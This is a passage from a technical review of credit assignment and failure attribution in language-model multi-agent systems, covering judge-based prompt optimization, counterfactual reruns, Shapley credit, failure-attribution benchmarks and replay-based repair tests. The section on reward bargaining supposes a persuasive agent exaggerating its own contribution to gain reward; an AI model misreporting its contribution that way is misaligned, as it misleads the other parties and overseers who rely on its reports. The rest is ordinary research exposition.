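credit of a prompt = the sum of its credits / the number of questions.

A separate prompt optimizer for each agent then uses these numbers to write the next candidate prompts. Suppose two of three runs fail, and in both the planner misread the question while the solver followed the plan correctly. The judge can attribute the failures to the planner only, while the system score alone would count against both agents.

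Zehle compared CANTANTE with two other prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2, giving each about 10 million tokens for the search. The agents ran on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over three random seeds.

| Test | Starting prompts | GEPA | MIPROv2 | CANTANTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 5.5 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 41.9 |
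| GSM8K (school maths) | 59.2 | 61.3 | 69.8 | 82.3 |
| HotpotQA | 9.7 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 11.9 |

Credit assignment accounts for only part of the large gains on the first two tests. In another experiment, Zehle removed the judge and gave every agent's optimizer the plain system score. After the same number of steps on GSM8K, accuracy was 13.4 points lower. When this version used the tokens saved by removing the judge to run more steps, its accuracy rose to 79.6 per cent, only 4.4 points lower than with the judge. That is still 9.8 points above MIPROv2's average, so most of the advantage over MIPROv2 seems to come from the rest of the search procedure.

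Zehle calls the comparison of runs the main cause of the gains, but the 4.4 points were measured with a single seed. CANTANTE's results on GSM8K had a standard deviation of 4.35 points across seeds. Switching to another prompt optimizer while keeping the judge added 3.2 points, almost as much as the judge did.

Group size mattered far more. With two runs per group instead of three, accuracy fell by 54.4 points to 29.6 per cent, well below the average for the starting prompts. Zehle attributes this to two runs differing in too many ways at once for the judge to separate the agents reliably.

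The credits are hard to check. The GSM8K system had three solvers with the same task and a fourth agent that combined their answers. The first solver's credits barely correlated with the system's score, the second's correlated more, and the third's correlated most. Zehle suggests that the combining agent attends more to answers that come later in its prompt. If so, the credits reflect a real property of the system. But the judge also reads the answers as text and may have the same bias. Masking each solver's answer in turn would help distinguish the two explanations.

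Other judges did badly in similar roles. GPT-4o couldn't predict which outputs would help the systems in Wu and colleagues' tests, and Lu and colleagues' judges often mispredicted what would happen without a particular agent. CANTANTE's judge has an easier task because it explains results it is given. Another method, CriticSearch, gives its judge both the correct answer and the full record. Zhang notes that its developers reported faster and more stable training.

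### Re-running from one decision

*The Trace Is the State* describes C3, short for Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment, which measures the effect of a decision by trying alternatives to it. The system first completes an ordinary run, and C3 records what each agent had seen when it acted. C3 then returns to a point where one agent acted and samples several different messages from that agent. The later agents finish the run after each message. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other messages.

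Suppose the planner writes three plans for one question, and finishing the run many times from each gives success rates of 80, 50 and 20 per cent. The first plan's credit is

80 − (50 + 20)/2 = +45 points.

The second plan gets 50 − (80 + 20)/2 = 0, and the third gets 20 − (80 + 50)/2 = −45. Training then makes plans like the first more likely and plans like the third less likely.

The credits depend on the comparison group. The second plan gets zero credit even though it works half the time, because it is no better than the average of the other two. Comparing plans with each other suits training, where the planner has to learn which plan to write, but it doesn't show whether the system needs a planner.

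COMA makes a similar comparison but relies on a critic's predictions for the actions the agent didn't take. C3 runs the rest of the system instead, so it has no critic whose mistakes could distort the credit. In the C3 paper's algorithm, the later agents actually run again, although Zhang describes C3 as usually asking a language model to imagine the alternative run.

Reruns take a lot of compute. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that the amount grows with the number of messages and the length of the run. If a run has ten messages, and C3 tries four alternatives for each and finishes the run twice from every alternative, it needs 80 partial runs. If these average half the length of a full run, they take as much compute as 40 full runs.

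### SHARP's Shapley credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents a training method called SHARP, which it describes as using Shapley credit. A planner splits a question into subtasks and gives them to workers, which can search the web or run code. A single language model plays all the roles, with a different prompt for each. Each agent's training reward is

0.9 × success + 0.9 × credit + 0.1 × valid use of tools,

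where success is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

The paper gives the Shapley formula but then replaces it with a simpler one for the workers:

credit of a worker = success − success with that worker masked.

A leave-one-out score for a single run is the system's score with a component's result included, minus its score with that result masked. In one example, a worker searched the web for a historical population figure and the system correctly answered 92 per cent. With the worker's result masked, the system relied on memory and wrongly answered 85 per cent. The correct answer scored 1 and the wrong answer scored 0, so the worker's credit was 1.

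If two workers find the same essential fact, both therefore get zero credit, like the two identical solvers under leave-one-out. The Shapley value would give each worker half the credit.

SHARP never masks the planner. It changes any negative worker credits to zero, averages the workers' credits, and gives the planner that average multiplied by a constant. With the two duplicate workers, the planner would therefore also get zero. A worker that spoils the answer lowers the planner's credit no more than one that does nothing.

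After training with SHARP, about 83 per cent of calls to workers had zero credit, meaning that masking the worker made no difference. About 13 per cent had positive credit and 4.4 per cent had negative credit. Some of the workers with zero credit were probably unnecessary and others may have duplicated one another's work, but engineers can't tell which from this credit.

SHARP's headline gains are 23.66 per cent over single agents and 14.05 per cent over other multi-agent systems. Each figure is a relative increase over the average of several competitors, including one that had no training. The fairest comparison is with MATPO, which trains a similar planner and workers on a shared reward. With both built on Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.56 per cent on four tests and MATPO averaged 30.81 per cent, a difference of 1.75 points, or 5.7 per cent in relative terms.

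The researchers also switched the credit on and off for different roles. On MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts, the results were:

| Agents receiving credit | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.00 |
| Planner only | 47.60 |
| Workers only | 48.00 |
| Planner and workers | 50.76 |

Assigning credit to both roles added 3.76 points on MuSiQue, more than the 1.60-point sum of the two separate gains. But the test set had only 200 questions, so the full gain amounts to about seven or eight questions, and the extra gain from combining the two amounts to about four. The result is encouraging, but these differences are too small to show that the two kinds of credit reinforce each other.

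Calculating the credit nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. If each of the 180 training steps used one batch, this would add about 33 hours on the cluster of 64 GPUs. But the trained system used about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100, which could save more computation than the extra training used if enough people use the system.

In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) also score agents by removing them, but present the score only as an estimate of an agent's marginal contribution. In their system, one agent thinks about a problem and another solves it. They report that giving agents explicit credit often helped on mathematics tests, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

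### Equal credit in AEL

There is also evidence that dividing credit more finely can do harm. In *AEL*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) built an agent that divides money among ten stocks. The agent has a planner, a set of tools and a memory of past decisions, and the standard version gives these three modules equal credit for each result. The researchers compared equal credit with two finer methods. One combined a record of each module's successes, the effect of replacing the module with a default, and its Shapley value over all eight coalitions. The other asked a language model to divide the credit.

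With equal credit, the agent's Sharpe ratio averaged 2.13 over five random seeds. It fell to 1.04 with the combined formula and to 1.49 with the language model.

In the standard version, however, only the memory module learns, by choosing among different ways of retrieving past experience, while the planner and tools stay fixed. Equal credit therefore just gives the memory module the ordinary reward for each decision. Since no other module is changing and adding noise to that reward, finer credit has little noise to remove and introduces errors of its own. The result doesn't show that equal credit works well when three modules learn at once. When the researchers let the planner evolve as well, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.41, which they blame on too little data.

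The size of the difference is also uncertain. After corrections to the code, an appendix gives Sharpe ratios of −0.07 and −0.53 for the two finer methods instead of 1.04 and 1.49. In an earlier set of experiments, the figures were 1.51 and 1.87, compared with 1.96 for equal credit. Equal credit came first every time, but its lead ranged from 0.09 to more than 2.

The test period had only 28 episodes, or about a week at four per trading day. A yearly Sharpe ratio estimated from so few returns has a standard error of about 6. Comparing methods over the same week removes some of this error, but a different week could easily produce a different ranking. Xu and colleagues describe credit assignment as an open problem.

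### Agents that negotiate over rewards

When agents have different owners, each may care more about its own reward than about the system's. *Shapley-Coop*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, lets such agents bargain. Each language-model agent reasons in writing about how much it and the others contribute, and uses this to propose a price for its help. After the task, the agents redistribute the reward. The paper reports that agents using the method cooperated more and divided rewards more fairly in two games and a simulated software project.

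Bargaining can lead to a deal that a fixed payment formula would rule out. Suppose each percentage point in the running example is worth one dollar, and running the planner costs its owner $8. The planner raises the full system's score by 10 points, so using it is worthwhile. But the owner would refuse a payment equal to the planner's Shapley value, which is only $6.70. Any price between $8 and $10 would leave both sides better off.

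The weakness is that the agents stand to gain from their own estimates of who contributed what. A persuasive agent could exaggerate its contribution, and the others could check its claim only by running the task without it. The Shapley formula doesn't prevent this if the agents supply its inputs.

### Whether finer credit is worth the cost

The best way to judge finer credit is to compare it with a simpler method that has the same budget. In Zehle's experiment, two-thirds of the apparent benefit disappeared once the version without credit could use the budget it saved for more steps. SHARP's results have no equivalent check. The version with credit scored 3.76 points higher on MuSiQue, but each training batch also took almost twice as long. Training the simpler version for longer might have produced some of the same gain.

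Finer credit should help most when many components change at once, because each component's signal then contains noise from the others. It should therefore help large systems most, but there is the least evidence about these systems, because most of the experiments that isolate the effect of credit used small teams. Zehle's had at most four agents. Large systems also produce longer records, so judging and re-running take more resources.

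An engineer whose system has only three or four components can often improve it without credit assignment. She can change one component, run the whole system on the same questions, and keep the change if the score rises. The difference in score directly measures the effect of that change, so there is no credit to divide. Learned rewards and judges are useful for choosing which changes to try when she has too many candidates to test this way.

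She still needs enough questions for the final test. Suppose a change lowers the true success rate from 50 to 48 per cent, and she tests each version on 100 questions. If the two results vary independently, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 points, so the worse version will score higher about four times in ten. With 2,000 questions per version, this would happen about one time in ten.

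## Can the component that caused a failure be found by reading the record?

When a run fails, an engineer usually has a log of what each component wrote and did. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for the failure. Using only the log is attractive because it avoids running the system again. In 2025, the best method identified the right step in about one log in seven. One method now succeeds on about half of the same logs, but researchers still disagree about how to decide which step is responsible.

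*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual definition of the agent responsible for a failure. That agent is the one that acted at the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

### One log with three culprits

Suppose someone asks the invented system for the price of the cheapest direct train from Paris to Milan on 3 May. All three components have access to the question.

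| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Writes "find the trains on 3 May and report the lowest price", leaving out "direct" |
| 2 | Solver | Finds a direct train for €60 and a train with one change for €35 |
| 3 | Solver | Answers "€35" without asking whether a change is acceptable |
| 4 | Checker | Confirms the date and the price, and approves the answer |

The right answer is €60. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the planner is responsible, because the solver would have reported the right train if the plan had included "direct". Correcting step 3 or step 4 would also have corrected the answer, but those steps came later.

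In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look instead for the point at which failure became inevitable. If a later component is meant to catch a mistake, they treat the run as recoverable until that component misses it, and so attribute the failure to that component.

One could also blame the first step that states something false. The plan leaves out a condition but makes no false claim, so the first false statement is the solver's answer at step 3. This rule is the easiest to apply to a log, because the reader doesn't have to imagine how the run would have continued after a correction. ProcessBench, a benchmark of written maths solutions, similarly marks the first wrong step.

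All three rules are defensible. An engineer who wants to prevent such mistakes would start with the planner, while one who wants to know why they reach customers would start with the checker. Dividing the blame among the three components is a separate problem that none of the rules addresses.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a dataset of 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Some logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and the rest come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose agents have fixed roles. For each log, expert annotators recorded the agent responsible for the failure and the decisive step, with an explanation.

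The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model as the judge:

- All-at-Once gives the judge the whole log and asks for the agent and the step.
- Step-by-Step shows the judge one more step at a time and stops when it reports the decisive error.
- Binary Search asks which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, and so on.

For a log of 64 steps, Binary Search needs six questions and Step-by-Step may need 64.

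The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent that caused the failure and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. Identifying the agent is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps to choose from. For example, a team of four agents may produce a log of fifty steps.

### Progress since 2025

Training a better judge was hard partly because few failures had been labelled. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) produced labels automatically. For each failed run, a model that knew the right answer went through the steps in order, proposed a small correction to each, and let the system continue from there. The first step whose correction led to success was labelled decisive. The corrections were not supposed to reveal the solution. Otherwise, a planner could make almost any run succeed by writing down the answer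 at step 1. The researchers also damaged single steps in successful runs and kept the runs that then failed.

This gave them more than 2,000 labelled runs, which they used to train a model with 8 billion parameters. They report that on Who&When it beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18 per cent. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing systems such as MetaGPT by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent.

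*Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the judge first narrow the log to a stretch that contains the failure and then look for the exact step. The paper reports gains in step accuracy of up to 24.27 per cent on Who&When. This figure and the 18.18 per cent for AgenTracer are each the largest gain over some competitor, so they don't show which method is better.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more useful comparison. It tested eight methods on the same 184 Who&When logs with the same underlying model. It also used 300 text logs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. The table shows some of its results with the model GLM-5.2, in per cent.

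| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-Once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Step-by-Step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary Search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| ErrorProbe | 59.8 | 43.5 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| CockpitHAT | 63.6 | 42.9 | 65.2 | 77.5 | 72.0 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

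Figures are comparable only within a column, so a method's higher score on Pro doesn't mean that it has improved.

In Deng and colleagues' own method, DeFA, a language model first maps how the steps depend on one another, for instance where a calculation uses a number from an earlier search. It then lists suspicious steps and traces where each mistake came from and what it affected. In one Who&When log, the task was to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. Another overlooked *Demon Slayer* in that table at step 16, and at step 19 the system gave the count as five instead of six. DeFA identified step 16 as the cause of the failure, as the annotators did.

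Newer models have helped some methods much more than others. With the three models Deng and colleagues tried, Binary Search found the exact step in 31.5 to 37.5 per cent of logs, more than twice the best result of 2025, while All-at-Once found it in 14.7 to 17.9 per cent. The comparison with 2025 is rough, since the two papers may have averaged over the logs differently. Larger models are not always better, either. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters identified the right step less often than one with 0.5 billion on part of the benchmark.

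DeFA outperforms All-at-Once mainly at naming the exact step. Counting answers within one step as correct raises All-at-Once's accuracy from 17.9 to 46.7 per cent, but DeFA's only from 52.7 to 57.1. The judge in All-at-Once may often find the right place but miscount the steps. Within three steps, the two methods are almost level, and with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, All-at-Once leads by 72.8 to 69.0 per cent. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate DeFA, although in a ten-step log "within three steps" can cover most of the run.

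### Inputs missing from the log

Who&When logs contain the agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. In the train example, the log wouldn't show whether the solver had received the original question or only the plan. If it had received only the plan, it didn't have the requirement that the train be direct. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

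Researchers built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures from three systems. It records each agent's prompt, full input and output, as well as the system's design and the results of tool calls. The researchers then removed some of this information and measured how often a judge that could search the log was right about the cause of a failure.

| Information available | Agent (per cent) | Step (per cent) |
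|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No description of the system | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| Neither | 54 | 17 |

Full information raised step accuracy by about 13 percentage points, a relative increase of 76 per cent. This is a large gain, and the developer only has to provide storage.

In these tests the judge was also given the right answer to the task. Without it, step accuracy fell from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent. The lower figure is closer to what an engineer can expect on a live system, where often nobody knows the right answer yet. TraceElephant's scores are lower than DeFA's 52.7 per cent, but the two aren't directly comparable because they come from different logs, models and rules for the decisive step.

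### Labels made by injecting errors

Human annotators have to guess which correction would have made a failed run succeed. *Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids this by replaying a successful run exactly up to some step, injecting an error there, and letting the system continue. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, explains that *Who&When Pro* keeps only the runs that then fail. The benchmark contains 12,326 labelled failures, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video.

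These labels have better causal support than an annotator's opinion, because the same run succeeded without the error. But an injected error may be easier to recognize than a natural one. With GLM-5.2, All-at-Once found the exact step in 69.7 per cent of the Pro logs but only 17.9 per cent of the Who&When logs.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether a judge needs to understand a run to find the error in it. They trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words and never compares one step with another. In the two Pro text systems that record the agent's reasoning, it found the injected error in 100 per cent of 311 logs from one and 95.2 per cent of 3,276 from the other. GPT-4.1, which read whole logs, found 58.8 per cent of the errors in the smaller set. The classifier must have recognized the injected steps by their wording, because it couldn't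 check them against earlier steps. For example, a step that declares a book ready to be placed is wrong only if nobody has found the book yet.

The smaller set contained another clue to the error's location. In 310 of the 311 logs, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped at the injected error, because the resumed steps contained no reasoning. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7 per cent. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points respectively.

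So a high score on Pro is weak evidence that a judge trained on Pro works well, at least for these two systems. It is stronger evidence for an untrained judge such as DeFA's, but it may still overstate how well the judge would do on natural failures. Xu and Gao compared the two kinds of failure in another benchmark, AFTraj. A classifier that read one turn at a time was right on 65.7 per cent of injected errors and 20.0 per cent of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1 and 54.5 per cent. Each method scored 50.3 per cent overall, so they would look equally good from that score alone.

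### Always naming the last step

A method can also score well without reading the record if the labels usually fall at the same position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested rules that always name the first, middle or last step. On three sets of failures from customer-service agents, naming the last step was right 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the time, and no method they tested did better.

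These three sets come from a collection that Naagarajan and Streif built on τ-bench, and the result doesn't hold on Who&When. The best such rules there were naming the last step, which was right on 12 per cent of the hand-built system's logs, and naming the first, which was right on 16 per cent of the others. Choosing the better rule for each part would get about 15 per cent of all the logs right, about the same as the best result of 2025 but far below DeFA's 52.7 per cent. On the hand-built system's logs, the judge's best original result was 8.8 per cent, which is worse than always naming the last step without reading the log.

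The rule of always naming the last step did so well on the customer-service failures because of how the researchers defined the label. They looked for an action that put the customer's goal out of reach, such as a wrong change to a booking. Re-running the system confirmed such an action in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the goal was still reachable. By convention, the label then goes to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On failures with a confirmed action, the rule did little better than chance.

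Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting a method's lift:

lift = the method's accuracy − the accuracy of the best rule that uses only position.

On the 88 per cent set, their own method was right 53 per cent of the time, a lift of −35 points. But a negative lift doesn't prove that a judge misread the run. Mistral-Small-24B was right on 41 per cent of this set, and its accuracy rose to 85 per cent when the researchers told it to name the step where the agent gave up. It had mostly been looking for an earlier cause, like someone who blames the planner in the train example when the label names the checker.

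### Logs with several culprits or none

Even experts who apply the same definition can make mistakes. *AgentRx* (2026) disputes a Who&When label that blames step 3, where an agent failed to open some documents. The agent later recovered, so that step did not cause the run to fail.

Many runs also contain more than one error. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81 per cent of the 143 logs in TRAIL, another benchmark, have more than one marked error, with an average of four. Other runs can fail without any agent being at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and set aside 12 because the agents' behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A method that always has to name an agent will be wrong about such runs.

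*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a single right answer. Three experts, chosen after interviews and a trial, read 289 logs independently and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, with a reason and a better action. They differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. In a typical disagreement, one expert expects the system to search the web first and marks the step where it writes code instead, while another accepts either approach.

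Some of this disagreement is about how to assign blame rather than what happened in the run, since In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guidance on what to blame. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators a rule. Before any discussion, the annotators' agreement was 0.64 on the step and 0.72 on the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two studies' measures of agreement aren't directly comparable, but even with a rule the annotators were some way from unanimous.

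MP-Bench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, ranks the steps of each log by the share of experts who marked them. Suppose all three experts marked the planner in the train example, two marked the checker and one marked the solver's answer. The planner would score 100 per cent, the checker 67 per cent and the solver 33 per cent. A judge that named the checker would be wrong if the planner were the only correct label, but here two of the three experts agree with it. To evaluate a model, In and colleagues prompt it several times and compare all the steps and reasons it gives with those the experts gave.

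Scored this way, the models agreed closely with the experts. According to In and colleagues, earlier benchmarks made models look bad mainly because they accepted only one answer. That conclusion seems too strong. With the same model and the same single labels, DeFA found the exact step almost three times as often as All-at-Once, which means much of the earlier difficulty came from the method.

Accepting several answers also makes it easier to score well by naming too many. Xu and Gao show this with Aegis, a benchmark in which several agents can be at fault. Blaming every agent in every log scored 49.2 per cent on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7.

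Someone debugging a system can use a ranked list without settling which rule is right. She can start with the steps that every reader marks, correct one, and rerun the system to see whether it succeeds.

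## What does re-running a failed system show about the cause?

From the log of the train example, it looks as if a better plan, a better answer or a stricter checker would each have produced the right price. An engineer can test such a claim by counterfactual replay, in which she restores a run to an earlier state, changes one thing and lets the system continue. To test the solver's answer at step 3, she would:

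1. Restore the run to the moment when the solver had found both trains but had not yet answered, including every file and message the components could use.
2. Replace the answer "€35" with a different action, such as rereading the original question.
3. Let the solver and the checker continue by themselves, and see whether the final answer is right.
4. Repeat this several times, because language models don't always respond the same way.
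5. Do the same again with the original answer in place, as a control.

Suppose the system succeeds in nine of ten runs after the change. Suppose it also succeeds in two of ten control runs with the original answer, because the checker sometimes catches the mistake on another try. The change then raises the success rate from 20% to 90%, or by 70 percentage points. Without the control runs, the engineer would credit the change with 90 points.

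### What a log leaves open

Zhang's survey of credit assignment reports that replay can give an unbiased estimate of a change's effect if both versions start from the same state, continue in the same way and are scored on the same test. The estimate is the average difference between their results, and it measures the effect of one action compared with one alternative.

The other result is that a log alone may not even show whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose a system has a setting that the log doesn't record, and it is equally likely to be 1 or 0. The solver searches the web when the setting is 1 and answers from memory when it is 0. Every run succeeds. The table adds what would have happened in two possible worlds if the solver had done the opposite.

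| Hidden setting | Solver's action | Result | Opposite action, world A | Opposite action, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches | success | failure | success |
| 0 | does not search | success | success | failure |

If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the effect of searching is the result with a search minus the result without one. In world A, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1 when the setting is 1 and 1 − 1 = 0 when it is 0, for an average of +½. In world B, the effects for the same two settings are 1 − 1 = 0 and 0 − 1 = −1, for an average of −½. Both worlds produce the same logs, so collecting more of them won't show whether searching helps or harms on average. Replay would show this. If the engineer restores a run in which the solver searched, including its setting, and blocks the search, the run fails in world A and succeeds in world B.

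Zhang built this example to show what can go wrong, and many logs are more informative. A log can reveal an effect if it records everything that influenced both the choice of action and the result, and if both actions sometimes occur in the same situation. This log omits the setting, and the action never varies within a setting.

### Redrawing a step

An engineer who doesn't know the right action can have the model choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool that does this. To assign credit to a step, the tool keeps all the earlier steps, has the same model choose again at that step, and lets the run continue. It repeats this many times. The tool can also force a particular action, replace the result of a tool call, edit the history, or switch to another model from some step onward, but it doesn't use these changes to assign credit.

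When the model redraws a step, it also makes all its later choices again, so a lower failure rate may be due to a later step. Suppose a run has three steps and fails exactly when step 2 goes wrong, which happens half the time. Starting from a failed run, redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100 to 50 per cent. Redrawing step 1 does too, because the model also repeats step 2. Redrawing step 3 changes nothing. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which redrawing still lowers the failure rate by more than chance would explain, which is step 2 in this example, and calls that step the point of commitment.

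This rule can give a different answer from the usual definition of the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. If the checker in the train example would catch the wrong price one time in ten, enough re-runs would reveal that small effect, and Shah's rule would attribute the failure to the checker instead of the planner. Redrawing also can't expose a mistake that a model makes every time.

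When several steps cause a failure together, Shah uses the Shapley value to divide the blame, treating the steps as members of a coalition. A step is in the coalition if it keeps its original action and outside it if the model chooses again. One test used an artificial run that failed only if two steps both went wrong, while a third step had no effect. The test's figures correspond to each of the two steps going wrong 30 per cent of the time when the model chooses again.

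Redrawing both steps leaves a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so together they account for 91 points. Redrawing only the later step removes 70 points. Redrawing the earlier one removes all 91, because the later one follows it. Adding these effects would give 161 points of credit for a 91-point change. The Shapley value gives each step

½ × (30 − 9) + ½ × (100 − 30) = 45.5 points.

Shah's estimates from sampled runs were 44 and 45 points, and about 0 for the irrelevant step. His tests used only artificial models with known causes, so they don't show how well the method works on real agents.

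### Testing corrections

Other methods try out corrections. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose up to three small corrections for each step of a failed run, and the system continues from each. If any correction leads to success, the step counts as responsible. If several work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

CausalFlow has no control condition, so a step can look responsible for a failure by chance. If an agent would succeed one time in five from a given step without any correction, at least one of three useless corrections would be followed by success 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³).

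The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43 per cent, but some of these repairs were predicted rather than tested by a re-run. For programming tasks, the researchers ran the corrected code. For two sets of web-search questions, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each set by hand and estimated the precision at 91 and 86 per cent. The prompt that asked for corrections also included the right answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Without the answer, the method scored 21 percentage points lower on one of these sets and 6 points lower on the other, so some of the repairs may have depended on it.

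CausalFlow tests one step at a time and doesn't divide credit between steps. If a run fails only because two steps both went wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so both count as fully responsible. If either mistake alone would have caused the failure, correcting one can leave the other in place, in which case neither step counts. The earlier step does count if the agent, continuing from the correction, no longer makes the later mistake.

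According to Bonagiri and colleagues, DoVer, a method for agent teams with an orchestrator, divides the log wherever the orchestrator makes a new plan and reads it to form a hypothesis about the cause. It then tests the hypothesis by editing a plan or a message at a saved checkpoint and letting the system resume. This should take fewer re-runs than trying every step, but it can't confirm a cause that was missed when reading the log. A successful edit also doesn't show how much of the failure came from a bad plan and how much from an agent that carried it out badly, because a clearer plan may make up for both.

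### Changing the inputs

Engineers can also look for faulty components before they have a particular failure to explain. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) slightly changes a system's inputs and checks how each component responds. The method suits chains of image-recognition networks, such as one for inspecting railways that the paper studies. An engineer might add artificial fog to a photograph and check that the object detector still finds the same objects. She needs to know how the answers before and after the change should be related, but not the right answer for any photograph.

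The test fails if any component breaks its rule. A component's failure contribution is

the number of failed tests in which it broke its rule / the number of failed tests.

If the detector breaks its rule in 15 of 20 failed tests and a later classifier breaks its rule in 10, their failure contributions are 0.75 and 0.5. The contributions add up to more than 1 because both components can break their rules in the same test.

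A high figure doesn't prove that the component is at fault. The classifier may break its rule only because the detector passed it the wrong part of the photograph. Chowdhury and D'Souza also warn against always blaming the component that fails first, since an earlier one may have made a subtle error that its rules don't cover. To tell these cases apart, an engineer could give the classifier the detector's original output and see whether it still fails.

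### How well models repair failures

Replay can also measure how well a language model diagnoses failures, without the human labels that earlier benchmarks rely on. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. They collected 62 repeatable failures, from runs averaging 66 steps. A failure counted as repeatable if the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and at most one in five restarts of the failed run succeeded.

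They gave each failed run to 13 language models, one at a time. The model saw the task and the whole record, and knew that the run had failed but not why. It had to choose one step and one replacement action. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action. The model couldn't send the agent instructions, because the experimenters removed explanations from the replacement action and shortened other text. The score is

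success rate after the correction − success rate with the original action.

If the agent succeeds in 80% of runs after the correction and 20% of runs in the control, the score is 80 − 20 = +60 points.

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent him an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email. The agent succeeded five times out of five with seven of the replacements, which scored +80, and four times with the other two, which scored +60. It succeeded once in the control. Claude Fable 5.1 instead had the agent look up an order nine steps before the email, which led to three successes, compared with none in the control, and also scored +60. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund amount just before the email and scored −60, because the agent succeeded three times out of five with the original refund and never with the new one.

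Scores for single failures are very noisy. A difference between four in five and one in five has a standard error of about 25 points. Averaging over all 62 failures gives a better estimate of each model's ability. Grok 4.7 had the highest average, +51.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from +40 to +63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3, but it scored +47.4 when the researchers let it reason for longer. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. There were five failures that no model ever repaired.

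The control made a large difference, because 27.7 per cent of the continuations succeeded even when the researchers replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps. A score without a control would have counted these successes as repairs. Canale and Soulis found no earlier replay method that reports a control at the same step. But REFLECT, which adds a repair message to a recorded conversation and runs the agent again, had already tested dummy repairs and repairs at the wrong step as controls.

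Always naming the last step, which did well on some labelled benchmarks, did badly here. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol correct the last step of every run, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1. How often a model picked the same step as most other models was also a poor guide to its success at repairs. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the majority most often but ranked eighth for repairs, and the correlation between the agreement and repair rankings was 0.43. Part of the mismatch between the rankings must be chance, because the repair ranking is so unreliable.

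Two-thirds of the failures came from one agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 attempts produced only three repeatable failures, and restarts of those usually succeeded. As agents improve, more of their failures may be occasional. Replay can still test those failures, but when the control often succeeds, a correction has less room to show an effect.

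### When a repair misses the cause

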